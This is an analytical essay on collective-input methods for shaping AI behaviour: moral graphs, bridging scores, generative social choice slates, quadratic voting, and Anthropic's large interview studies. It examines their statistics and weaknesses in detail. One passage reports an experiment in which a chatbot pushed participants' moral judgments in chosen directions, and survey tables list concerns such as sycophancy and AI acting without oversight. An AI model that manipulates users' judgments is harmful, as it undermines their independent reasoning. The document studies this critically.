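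The results therefore suggest that people enjoyed the whole process more than they enjoyed Pol.is, but the interview alone could explain the difference. To test this, an organiser could interview everyone, then randomly assign half to judge stories and half to vote on the cards as they would on Pol.is. If the two halves were equally satisfied, the moral graph would have added nothing to participants' experience, though it might still produce a better ranking.

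Even clearly higher satisfaction would not show that the method records people's values correctly. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that when a system collects values as free text, a satisfied user may have been understood or subtly manipulated, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They think a stricter format for values helps, but a satisfaction survey still couldn't distinguish the two cases. The institute also pointed out that participants had rated the process without using a model trained on the result, and it expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

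### Whether the values carry over to new questions

A developer can't interview the public about every question a chatbot might receive, so values from one scenario need to be useful in others. To test whether they are, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from their chosen scenario and from others, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen one. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios.

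The near-identical percentages fit the team's view that the values generalise, but they would also be likely if participants had picked cards because the titles sounded nice. Participants turned down more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything, but they could have been selective without thinking about the scenario.

The team's method of selecting cards weakens the result further. They took the 12 cards that people had chosen most often when shown them and the 12 newest, ranked these by similarity to the participant's own value, and displayed the top six. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to help the pregnant girl find a mentor would tend to see the parenting cards most similar to that value. The test shows that people accept a card from elsewhere when it resembles their own, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an arbitrary card from the abortion interviews would help with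 a question about weapons.

The test would have been more informative with a few deliberately unsuitable cards, such as "Religious Adherence" for the question about the rioters' weapons. The team's conclusion would be much stronger if participants avoided those cards and still chose suitable ones from other scenarios, but their choices would mean very little if they picked the unsuitable cards as often as any others.

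In a demonstration, one of the paper's authors played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, a subject outside the three scenarios. At each turn, GPT-4 looked up suitable cards from the graph and used them to write its reply. For comparison, the team had Claude 2.1 pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of a similar conversation. The cards are more specific than a principle such as avoiding the impression of medical authority. But no independent raters assessed the replies, and the two conversations differed in more than the values used.

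A commenter on the team's forum announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, offered another explanation, that the method's success came mainly from the language model that turns values into replies. Such a model, the commenter thought, already has a good deal of common sense and needs little prompting. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-4 the same conversation three times, once with the cards, once with a single sentence about being thoughtful, and once with no instructions. Parents would then compare the replies without knowing which was which.

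### The experts on abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that experts' values "often" rise to the top of the graph, but the evidence they present concerns one value.

For the abortion scenario, the team counted women who had considered an abortion as experts. A language model searched the transcripts for participants who mentioned having had or considered one, and found 60 conversations. These had produced 20 different values, the most common being "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). As the team added arrows from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

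The team seems to have picked "Informed Autonomy" because it was the experts' most common value, which is better than picking a top-ranked value and then looking for experts who had expressed it. With dozens of values in the graph, a value chosen at random would probably not rank at the top. But the paper doesn't report how many of the other participants expressed "Informed Autonomy". If men expressed it just as often, its rise had nothing to do with expertise. The other 19 values came from about 47 of the 60 conversations, and the paper doesn't report how they fared.

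At least one of these values probably lost. The woman who wanted ChatGPT to encourage only Christians in their faith seems to count as an expert, since she said she would once have had an abortion. Her card, "Religious Adherence", finished below "Faith-anchored personal growth". People who have faced the same decision can draw opposite lessons from it, and the graph has to rank some experts' values above others'. A stronger test would compare the average final rank of all the experts' values with that of everyone else's across several scenarios.

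### Fifteen votes per arrow

The trial could have collected at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the paper's 100 arrows. The average is lower if any votes went to pairs that never received an arrow. A random sample of 15 people has a margin of error of about ±25 percentage points.

If 55% of Americans would reject a particular move from one value to another, about a third of random samples of 15 people would still have a majority in favour. In those cases, the graph would gain an arrow that most Americans disagree with. Larger majorities are stronger evidence, but they still give only a rough estimate of public support. If 12 out of 15 people said yes, support in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

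The 15 or so people who voted on any one arrow probably didn't match the country's population the way the full sample did. The system matched stories to each participant's own value, so mostly religious participants would have judged a move between two religious values. This has an advantage, since they may understand those values best.

The two published accounts also give different numbers of arrows. The first report considered only the 71 pairs with enough votes and dropped two of them, leaving at most 69 arrows, while the paper has 100. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it requires only a majority for an arrow, so it may include pairs that the first report left out for having too few votes. If so, some of the 100 arrows rest on considerably fewer than 15 votes.

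The institute released its data, so anyone could test how much the small numbers matter without recruiting new participants. They could randomly leave out half of the voters, rebuild the graph, and repeat this a thousand times. If "Informed Autonomy" came first in nearly every version, the small numbers would matter little. If other values often came first, the published ranking would be partly due to luck.

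The small number of votes also weakens what may be the trial's most attractive finding, that Republicans and Democrats agreed about which values were wiser. If each party supplied a third of the participants, the average arrow had about five votes from each party. To confirm the agreement, the institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but had both voted that the same third value was wiser than the one they had chosen. Such a case takes only two people, so among 500 participants who mostly say yes to the stories they read, many will turn up even if the parties disagree on average.

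The survey answers are better evidence about the parties, because each percentage is based on far more people. Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did, were more likely to find the process clarifying, and were more willing to trust it to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants. So neither party seems to have felt that the chatbot favoured the other side, which is an achievement given that the interviews covered abortion and 6 January.

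### Stories that only ran one way

Every story presented the move as a gain in wisdom, so the majorities are weak evidence about which way an arrow should point. If readers said yes 70% of the time regardless of what a story claimed, about 95% of stories would win a majority among 15 readers, and so would about 95% of stories claiming the opposite. The team would therefore see nearly the same consensus about the direction of its arrows whether participants shared an idea of wisdom or just liked happy endings.

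Neither account reports votes on both a story and its reverse. The institute calls the two arrows it dropped "bidirectional", which could mean that GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions for those pairs, but two pairs would be too few to measure the effect.

It is also unclear how participants could object, because the sources list different options. According to the first report, participants could say that the person in the story had become wiser, had become less wise, or had taken up an unrelated concern, or that they were unsure. The paper lists only yes, no and not sure. The longer list is more useful because a vote for "less wise" is evidence that the arrow should point the other way, while a plain no might only mean that the two values are largely unrelated. If participants could choose "less wise" and rarely did, that would count somewhat in the team's favour, although they would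 still have been responding to a narrator who had just explained why the change was an improvement.

The experiment by Teng and colleagues gives some reason to worry about the direction of influence in particular. The chatbot pushed 26 participants to judge some acts more leniently and others more strictly, and on average their judgments shifted accordingly. A story on a screen may well have less influence because it can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can, but it could still be enough to tip a vote among 15 people.

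### Limits and later work

The team limited the trial to Americans because of cost, and doesn't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. For questions where one group can gain only if another loses, the team suggests an ordinary vote or separate models for different groups.

Even with a perfect sample, the graph would still be limited to what people have learned from human situations, and a chatbot may face situations that no human has. For example, it can talk with hundreds of millions of people at once, and nobody has had the chance to learn how to do that wisely.

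The same commenter on the forum announcement asked whether the team had data on how the results change under sensible changes to the process. Those would include changes to the order of the interviews, the wording of the stories, the choice of model and the rule for drawing arrows. The published trial used one version of each.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to follow the trial with a much larger one, covering 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting people and running the models would cost $50,000. It seems to have taken a different next step, as its *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as work in progress, intended for training an open-source model. "Synthetic" suggests that a language model generated the values and arrows. Such a graph could show whether the format is useful for training, but not whether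 a second group of people would reach the same judgements as the first.

Klingefjord's *Wise AI* described the same plan to donors on Manifund, a site that raises money for research. He expected the project to take four to six months and produce a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper. Paid online workers would evaluate the model. The appeal raised $5,550. In his final report, he wrote only that the funding had come from other sources, and referred readers to the institute's newsletter for updates.

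As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the trial. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still drew on the 2024 paper for their account of values cards. A repeat would now use a much more capable model than GPT-4. The newer model would probably interview people better and write more persuasive stories, so the organisers would have even more reason to run each story in both directions.

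## Combining answers by votes, slates and group discussion

The moral graph ranks values based on participants' judgements of which of two is wiser. Most other teams in OpenAI's programme asked people whether they agreed with a statement and combined the answers in different ways. An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter.

Ten people discuss whether ChatGPT should remember earlier conversations. The seven who live in cities like the idea, and the three who live in the country don't. Each person then rates how well three statements capture their opinion, from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 counts as agreement.

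| Statement | Persons 1–4 (city) | Person 5 (city) | Persons 6–7 (city) | Persons 8–10 (country) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remember everything unless the user turns this off | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B. Never remember anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C. Remember only what the user asks it to | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the organisers choose the statement with the most support, A wins with seven people in favour, compared with six for C and three for B. The three people in the country get a rule they rated 0.

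### Support in every group

Konya and colleagues tried to find statements that nobody's group rejects. They scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. In the example, everyone in the city agrees with A but nobody in the country does, so A scores 0. Three of the seven city people and all three country people agree with C, so it scores 43% and wins, although nobody gave it a 4. This is one form of the bridging that Klingefjord and colleagues rejected for the moral graph.

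The team ran its process three times, for guidelines on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run began with 250 to 300 Americans in a text session on Remesh, a platform for group discussions. They read background material and typed answers to open questions. After each question, they voted on some of the other participants' answers and chose between pairs of them. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so a model predicted how each participant would have voted on the rest.

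Konya and colleagues collected about 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes per run, or about 20 votes per answer. If 250 people answer a question, 20 votes per answer is only 8% of the votes they could cast, and the model has to predict the rest. Republicans made up just over a quarter of the sample, so they would have cast only about five of the 20 votes on a typical answer. The estimates of support within each group at this stage were therefore mostly based on the model's predictions.

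GPT-4 then summarised the answers with the highest bridging scores and drafted policy clauses from them. For each clause, the software found the answer that best supported it, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the clause followed from that answer. The team multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging score to get the clause's score. For example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.48, because GPT-4 rated it 0.8 and the supporting answer had 60% support in the group that favoured it least. The facilitators chose 7 to 15 clauses from the ranked list of 30 to 40.

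The scores let the facilitators trace a clause back to something a participant wrote, but they could still skip a clause they disliked. The drafting prompt could also influence the result, because it included two examples of good clauses. One was for the AI to help users understand political topics without persuading them. The final guidelines on war require the AI to refuse persuasive arguments for violence and to stay neutral. Participants may well have wanted this anyway, but the example makes it harder to be sure.

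Next, experts whom the facilitators knew personally suggested changes. Doctors pointed out that the medical draft mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them, and proposed a ranking from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. The team added the ranking as a clause. In the final vote, 64% of the public supported it, the second-lowest figure in the medical guidelines, while 81% supported a clause requiring the AI to say that it isn't a doctor. The ranking gives a model much clearer instructions, so its low support isn't a good reason to drop it.

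A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the revised draft and gave reasons for and against it. The facilitators made further changes and compiled the most widely accepted reasons on each side. Finally, 1,000 new participants read the guidelines and these reasons, and voted on each clause and then on the whole document.

| Guidelines | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest of 19 groups |
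|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% |

Each of the three documents had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. These figures come from real votes, which are much better evidence of agreement than the predictions used for the first draft. For medical advice, support differed more by gender than by party. Men were 10 percentage points more supportive than women, while the largest gap between parties was 6 points.

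However, participants could only accept or reject one document, and might have preferred another if the team had offered it. The order of the votes may also have raised support. When the team asked people about the whole policy before and after they voted on its clauses, support was higher the second time. Konya and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberation, but people who have just approved most of the clauses may also find it awkward to reject the document.

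Another problem was that the sample liked AI more than the public did. In the vote on medical advice, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew survey, and only 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 52%. Support for the guidelines was 87% among the excited, 78% among those who felt equally excited and concerned, and 54% among the concerned. Weighting these figures by Pew's shares gives:

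(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) / 0.98 ≈ 66%

Dividing by 0.98 accounts for the 2% of Pew's respondents who fall into none of the three categories. Support of 66% is still a clear majority, but is 9 points below the reported figure. The correction is rough because it assumes that attitudes to AI are the only relevant difference between the sample and the public.

One of the most popular clauses said the guidelines should be expanded and updated regularly as new issues arise and AI improves. It won 74% support in the medical guidelines, 92% in those on war and 88% in those on vaccines, an average of 85%. The clause is useful advice to developers about how long a consultation stays valid, but it doesn't specify how a chatbot should answer anyone. People who dislike the current rules also have as much reason to support it as people who like them.

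### The minority that bridging missed

According to OpenAI, every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. These participants strongly disagreed with the results after the majority outvoted them.

This could happen in a process designed to find common ground because the team measured common ground between groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. If people who oppose all restrictions make up a tenth of every group, a restriction can still have 90% support in each of them.

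The same thing would happen in the invented example if the people who dislike memory were spread evenly between city and country. A would have 70% support in both places, and C would have 60%. Bridging would choose A, as a majority vote would. The three opponents would be no better off, because bridging protects a minority only if the organisers have made it one of their groups.

An organiser can instead use the votes to find groups of people who tend to agree. People who consistently vote against restrictions could then count as a group even if they have nothing else in common. According to OpenAI, Energize AI's Aligned project used an algorithm similar to that of Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) in which users attach corrections to posts. Community Notes publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

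This creates the opposite problem, because under the strictest bridging rule a group of any size can block a statement. If 5% of participants reject every restriction, no restriction scores above 0, even one on helping people build bombs. Konya and colleagues limited this danger in their final vote by choosing groups of at least 100 people. They also propose a formula that allows a compromise between bridging and an ordinary majority:

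R = Σ w_j a_j / Σ w_j, where w_j = e^(α(b − a_j)) × s_j^β

R is a weighted average of the support a_j in each group, s_j is the group's share of the population, and b is the lowest support in any group. With α = 0 and β = 1, each group counts according to its size, so R is overall support. As α grows, the groups with the least support for a statement get more weight, until R equals b.

In the original example, A leads C by 70% to 60% when α is 0 and β is 1. They tie at about 56% when α is 0.6, and C wins at higher values of α. The formula makes the choice explicit, but whoever sets α could decide the outcome. The team used only the lowest-group score in its experiments and considers the best measure an open question.

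### A statement for every large enough group

*Generative Social Choice*, by a Harvard team (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), takes a different approach to minorities. Its method produces a slate of several statements instead of looking for one that everyone can accept. Participants answered a written survey, but the method could also use interview transcripts.

The method uses a language model to predict how highly a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written, and to write a statement that a group would support. For the second task, the program gives the model a set of people and a number r, and the model has to write the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. If r equals the size of the set, even the least satisfied person has to find the statement acceptable. If r is 1, the statement only has to please one of them.

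With n people and a slate of k statements, each statement represents n/k people. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Ask for a statement that n/k of the remaining people would rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Remove the n/k people who would rate it highest, since they now have a statement.
4. Repeat until the slate is full.

For a slate of two, each statement in the example has to represent five people. The model here can choose only among A, B and C, for simplicity. The fifth-highest rating is 4 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, so A goes on the slate and persons 1 to 5 are removed. The second statement has to suit all of persons 6 to 10. Their lowest rating is 0 for both A and B but 3 for C, so the slate is A and C.

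B is missing because its three supporters are too few to fill half of the slate. With a slate of five, each statement represents only two people, so if ties go to A, A gets three places and B and C get one each. In practice, the model would usually write three variations on A.

Fish and colleagues prove that the algorithm represents at least one member of any large enough group that shares a view. If at least n/k people would all rate some statement 3 or higher, at least one of them is assigned to a statement that he or she rates 3 or higher. The same holds for any other rating.

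The proof starts from the first member of the group to leave. The whole group was still there at the start of that round, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at least 3. It would have chosen a different statement only if at least n/k people also rated that one at least 3. The member who left was among the n/k people who rated the chosen statement highest, so that member must have rated it at least 3.

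However, the guarantee covers only one member of the group, and the others may get statements they like much less. The guarantee also requires each statement to represent the same number of people, give or take one. Without this condition, a slate of five could satisfy the seven city people with one copy of A and give the other four places to the three people in the country.

### How well the slate worked in practice

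The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement, which no real model does. The Harvard team therefore tested how well a model does both tasks in a pilot about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, 100 Americans answered four open questions about this and rated six example statements. To test how well GPT-4 could predict ratings, the team gave it each participant's answers and five of their ratings, and had it predict the remaining one. The 600 predictions were typically within one step of the real rating on the five-point scale. GPT-4 tended to avoid extreme ratings, but this matters little as long as higher predictions go with higher real ratings.

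Writing statements was harder. When the team put everyone's answers into one prompt, GPT-4 wrote bland statements that seemed intended to please everybody, and small changes to the prompt changed the result. So the team had it write several candidate statements, each from a smaller group's answers, and used the predicted ratings to choose among them. The most reliable candidates were based on answers from people with similar opinions, which suggests that a model summarises a divided public better when something else first groups people by opinion.

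Four of the five statements on the final slate concerned privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth said that a chatbot shouldn't give false or misleading information. The slate is fairly accurate, even if it may seem to miss different views, because when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that 72 of the 100 participants had mentioned privacy or user control. Truthfulness got one place, slightly less than its 48 mentions might suggest, although most of the people who mentioned it had also mentioned privacy or control.

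The team then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 75% said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and another 18% said "mostly". Nobody preferred a different statement to the one assigned, even though each statement had to be assigned to the same number of people.

These results are encouraging because the new participants had played no part in writing the statements. But people were matched to statements after rating all five, so the figure counts each person's rating of a favourite, or of a statement they rated equally highly. This raises the figure even if people rate carelessly. If everyone chose ratings at random, with a one-in-four chance of choosing "perfectly" for each statement, 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, would choose it at least once. People surely didn't answer at random, but the calculation shows why the 75% needs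 a baseline.

The first survey allows a partial comparison. GPT-4 had written the six example statements before seeing anyone's answers, and 49 of the 100 participants said that one of them, about always letting users opt out of personalisation, captured their opinion perfectly. Fish and colleagues warn against comparing the two surveys directly, because the first group had spent much longer thinking about the subject. Even so, that statement did well enough that a fair test would include a whole slate of statements written without public input.

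With larger groups, everyone's answers may not fit into one prompt. The team proved that if opinions had no pattern, and each prompt could hold answers from only an eighth of the participants, the number of prompts needed would grow exponentially with the number of people. If opinions do follow some pattern, a random sample of answers in each prompt is enough, and the sample size need not grow with the population. It does grow with roughly the fourth power of the slate's length, so a slate of ten could need samples 16 times as large as a slate of five. Newer models accept longer prompts, which makes this less of an obstacle.

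*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper, sets a limit for the whole slate, such as total length, and lets statements use different shares of it. A statement that uses half the limit has to represent half the people. This addresses a weakness of slates with one statement per side, which can look evenly balanced even if 70% of people are on one side. The guarantee is now approximate, so a large group may end up with statements somewhat worse than one they could have agreed on.

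### Letting people vote more strongly on some things

The three country people in the example care a lot about memory, but a simple vote gives their opposition no more weight than the mild support of persons 6 and 7. The Inclusive.AI project tried to record how strongly people felt by giving them tokens to spend on votes.

For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited people with disabilities and people from the Global South. They asked how an image generator should respond to a request for "a CEO" or "a nurse", particularly how varied the people in its pictures should be. A chatbot moderated the group discussions, and the participants then voted on a set of proposals. Because these votes decided which proposal won, the chatbot affected the result mainly through what it asked and whom it encouraged to speak, unlike GPT-4 in the Remesh process.

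The team randomly varied whether participants ranked the options or used quadratic voting, in which casting v votes for an option takes v² tokens. It also randomly varied whether participants had equal numbers of tokens or a 20/80 distribution, which presumably means that a fifth of them held four-fifths of the tokens.

Quadratic voting lets a minority win on a subject it cares about, but each additional vote takes more tokens than the last. Suppose the ten people in the example each have 40 tokens to divide among several questions. The seven city people each spend 4 tokens on memory, which gives A two votes per person, or 14 in total. The other three each spend 36, which gives B six votes per person, or 18 in total. B wins, but its supporters each have only 4 tokens left for the other questions.

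Setting the number of tokens required at the square of the votes cast also limits the advantage of having more tokens. If two people have 400 tokens each and eight have 25 each, the two hold 80% of the tokens. But if each person puts all their tokens on one option, the two get 20 votes each and the eight get five each, so both groups have 40 votes in total. The two still have four times as much influence per person as the others, which is hard to justify in a consultation described as democratic.

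Different voting systems produced different winners in the experiment, although the discussions had shown a good deal of agreement about values. An organiser who chooses the voting system after seeing the discussions could therefore influence the result without changing anyone's opinion. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic of the four combinations. Their rating shows that people liked the combination, but not that it produced the best rule for the image generator.

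Moats and Ganguly found no significant difference in satisfaction with the voting methods between the disabled Americans and the people from the Global South, but they did find one between people who had trusted AI beforehand and people who had distrusted it. Moats and Ganguly don't say which group was more satisfied, but the difference is one reason they suspect that sceptics may need human moderators.

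The experiment can't show whether they do, because it varied the voting and not the moderator. People who distrust AI might have disliked the chatbot, the subject, or the idea that an AI company would listen to them. Dislike of the chatbot is a plausible explanation, because Rappler's participants found human moderators more trustworthy than its chatbot. An organiser could test it by randomly assigning people who distrust AI to a human or a chatbot moderator and keeping the voting the same.

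A later trial of the platform was about how AI should interpret politically sensitive videos. Sharma, Potter and colleagues interviewed 10 journalists about the videos and had 114 other people deliberate on Inclusive.AI. An earlier version of the study, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), again favours quadratic voting with equal power and reports that this helped minority voices. But the paper compares the process with decisions by a few AI companies, and almost any consultation would probably satisfy participants more than having no say.

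### Agreement after a conversation

Participants in the Remesh process read each other's answers but never spoke to one another. Konya and colleagues kept contact impersonal to reduce bias. Deliberation at Scale put groups of three or four people on video calls with an AI facilitator instead of a human one. The participants proposed statements, discussed them and said whether they agreed.

Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes team member CeesJan Mol on the third and final test, which involved 449 people, enough for between 112 and 150 calls. Participants gave 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves, and the team was confident that people agreed on 226 of the statements.

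Each of the 226 statements received an average of about 11 opinions. Even if 11 randomly chosen people all agreed with a statement, support in the population could be as low as about 72%, and most of the statements probably didn't have unanimous support. The results are a good source of ideas for a larger vote, but they don't by themselves show what the public accepts.

People on a call also influence one another, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence of public opinion than four matching answers given separately. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between opinions within a group. With calls of four and a correlation of 0.2, the 449 participants would provide about as much information as 281 people asked separately.

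This isn't necessarily a reason to avoid discussion. People on a call can point out a consequence that others have missed, and an opinion that survives an objection may be worth more than a first reaction. But this depends on people staying and talking to each other. Some of Mol's participants left partway through, which in a group of three leaves only two people to talk. One participant couldn't tell whether the others had seen any of their answers, because nobody responded.

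### One rule or several

OpenAI describes a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. Collective Dialogues, Aligned and Recursive Public all looked for proposals that opposing groups would support. Such proposals help a developer who needs a single default, but Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't handle cases where no consensus exists and somebody still has to decide. Searching for consensus can also make a divided public look united, because it removes contested answers before anyone votes on a final document.

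A slate keeps more of the disagreement but leaves the decision to someone else. A developer that receives A three times, B once and C once knows roughly how common each view is, but still doesn't know whether ChatGPT should remember anything. It could make A the default because A has the most places, or C because C would upset fewer people, but either way the developer would be making the choice that the consultation was supposed to inform.

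Disagreements about memory are easy to resolve because each user can choose a setting without imposing it on anyone else. Individual settings wouldn't work for the people in the Remesh sessions who opposed all restrictions. Those who want a chatbot to refuse questions about making explosives are mostly worried about what other people will ask, so a restriction that anyone can turn off wouldn't address their concern.

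## Summarising thousands of conversations

An interview produces a few pages of conversation, rather than the short statements that people rate in votes and slates. Participants may tell a story, change their mind or bring up something they weren't asked about. Anthropic collected 80,508 such conversations in one week of December 2025. At five minutes each, one person would need about 6,700 hours to read them, or more than three years of full-time work. Organisers therefore have a language model do most of the reading, and a developer usually sees a list of themes with percentages.

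### From a conversation to a percentage

A participant might write, "I asked it about my blood test and it told me to see a doctor. I can't afford a doctor, that's why I asked." The software usually starts by splitting such an answer into separate claims, such as that the chatbot sends people to doctors too readily and that this person can't afford one. Single claims are easier to sort than whole conversations, but splitting them up loses the connection between them. Someone who found the same advice condescending would contribute the same first claim, even though the chatbot would have to change in a different way to satisfy each person.

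The software then groups similar claims. Some tools do this with embeddings, as the moral-graph team did to find duplicate cards. Others have a model read some of the answers, propose themes and assign every answer to one or more of them. Embeddings tend to capture the subject of a sentence better than the position it expresses. "It should always tell people to see a doctor" and "It should stop telling people to see a doctor" share most of their words and may well end up in the same group. Pol.is groups people by their votes, so it would separate the supporters of these two statements. The Recursive Public team had such votes as well as a language model's summaries, but private interviews produce no votes that could reveal a bad grouping.

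Each group also needs a label. "Excessive medical caution" and "Access to healthcare" would both fit the answer about the blood test, but a developer would respond to them differently. The software then counts only the people whose answers match the label, so it treats people who never mentioned doctors the same as people who like the chatbot's advice.

Finally, a model or a researcher writes the report and picks quotations. Several tools for public consultations follow roughly this sequence. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, extracts claims, groups them by topic and lets readers open the quotations behind each claim. The UK government's Consult sorts consultation responses into themes for officials to check. The sensemaking tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, sort statements into topics and summarise them. Links to quotations help readers spot claims in the report that no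 participant made, but they are much less help in finding claims the report left out, because those claims have no links.

### The test on 1,250 professionals

Anthropic first tried its interviewer on 1,250 people from crowdworking platforms, all of whom had another main job. It recruited 1,000 from a range of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 from the sciences. After the interviews, a researcher worked with Claude to answer the questions in the research plan and find illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool grouped the themes and estimated how many participants raised each one.

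Participants also filled in a survey, and the published results mix its percentages with counts from the interviews. In the survey, 86% of the general group said AI saved them time. Anthropic reports that 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work in their interviews. The two percentages measure different things, because everyone in the survey had to answer the question about time, whereas the 31% who didn't mention stigma may have felt it without bringing it up.

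According to Anthropic, all 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, a suspiciously neat result. Even if that is true, a tool that detected this wish 95% of the time would find it in all 125 conversations only about once in 600 attempts. Either the tool detected the wish almost perfectly or the category was loose enough to fit nearly anything a creative person might say about control. The count also doesn't show that many of the same participants admitted AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

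A summary that reports only the most striking figure can mislead. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, but trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews. A company could cite only the 91% to argue for releasing a research assistant quickly, even though many of the same scientists explained why they wouldn't yet trust one.

Anthropic released all the transcripts, with the participants' consent, so other researchers can count the themes again using different categories or a different model. Anthropic acknowledges that these researchers might emphasise other aspects of the conversations or reach other conclusions.

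### What 80,508 people wanted

For the December study, Anthropic asked Claude users its fixed questions about hopes and concerns in 70 languages, and published the results on 18 March 2026. It believes this was the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The largest earlier ones it found, the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies and a World Bank project on poverty, each included about 60,000 people.

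*Compacting*, a blog post that quotes the study's appendix, reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people but left about 32,000 conversations out of its headline figure, discarding them as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam is sensible, but very short answers can be sincere, and people with little to complain about are particularly likely to give them. Anthropic reports that about 11% of participants expressed no concern about AI. If half of the discarded participants also had no concerns, the share among everyone interviewed would be about 22%.

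Claude labelled each remaining person with a single main hope. Professional excellence was the most common, followed by personal transformation (13.7%), which includes emotional support and better health, and managing daily life (13.5%). Free time came next, then financial independence (9.7%), solving society's problems (9.4%), entrepreneurship (8.7%), learning (8.4%) and creative expression (5.6%). About 1% did not express a hope.

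The single-choice rule makes the percentages add up to 100, but it requires Claude to decide what each person wants most. Someone who hopes to start a business, earn enough to stop worrying and spend more time at home could belong in three of these categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable for telling common hopes from rare ones than for ordering neighbouring categories. Personal transformation leads managing daily life by only 0.2 percentage points, so moving about 80 people from the first category to the second would make them equal.

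When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% of participants said yes. The largest group, 32.0% of participants, described faster or automated work, and 17.2% described AI as a partner in thinking. The remaining 19% said AI had fallen short or couldn't yet do what they had in mind. For example, one German participant wanted it to empty the dishwasher and leave painting and poetry to people.

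For concerns, Claude could apply several labels to one person. Participants raised 2.3 on average.

| Concern | Share | What Anthropic includes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, fake citations, the effort of checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive |
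| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Lost skills, students avoiding learning |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda, loss of a shared reality |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Tracking, exploitation of data |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Scams, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Loss of purpose, human expression losing its value |
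| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Paternalistic filtering, blocked legitimate uses |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Loneliness, compulsive use |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | Agreeing too readily, encouraging delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable AI, human extinction |

Smaller groups mentioned bias and discrimination (5%), intellectual property (4%), environmental costs (4%), harm to children and other vulnerable people (3%), democracy (3%) or geopolitics (2%).

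### Where the categories came from

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether the examples in one category label came from respondents or researchers. If respondents supplied them, the label is a finding about what people said, but if researchers wrote them beforehand, it is closer to an instruction telling Claude what to look for.

The appendix passages quoted in *Compacting* partly answer this. Anthropic grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm and derived the categories from those groups, so the broad themes seem to have come from participants. But a person or model still had to choose the examples that describe each theme. The same uncertainty affects the main text, where Anthropic writes that people without concerns tended to see AI as a neutral tool and compared it to electricity or the internet. That group has nearly 9,000 members, and the sentence would be equally accurate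 whether it summarised a handful of memorable answers or several thousand. Publishing the number of people who made each comparison would show which it was.

The boundaries between categories are also blurry. Anthropic illustrates misinformation by quoting an American who complained that an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong" imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". The complaint fits the unreliability category at least as well, since that category includes the effort of checking. Claude may have applied both labels. But if it often used the misinformation label for chatbots' ordinary mistakes, the 13.6% overstates how many people worried about deepfakes and propaganda.

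Unreliability appears in the list of concerns at 26.7%, but a separate analysis of benefits and harms found that 37% of participants discussed how it gets in the way of good decisions. The second analysis counted anything substantive a person said anywhere in the interview. Both figures could be right, but the change in definition makes a difference of more than 8,000 people.

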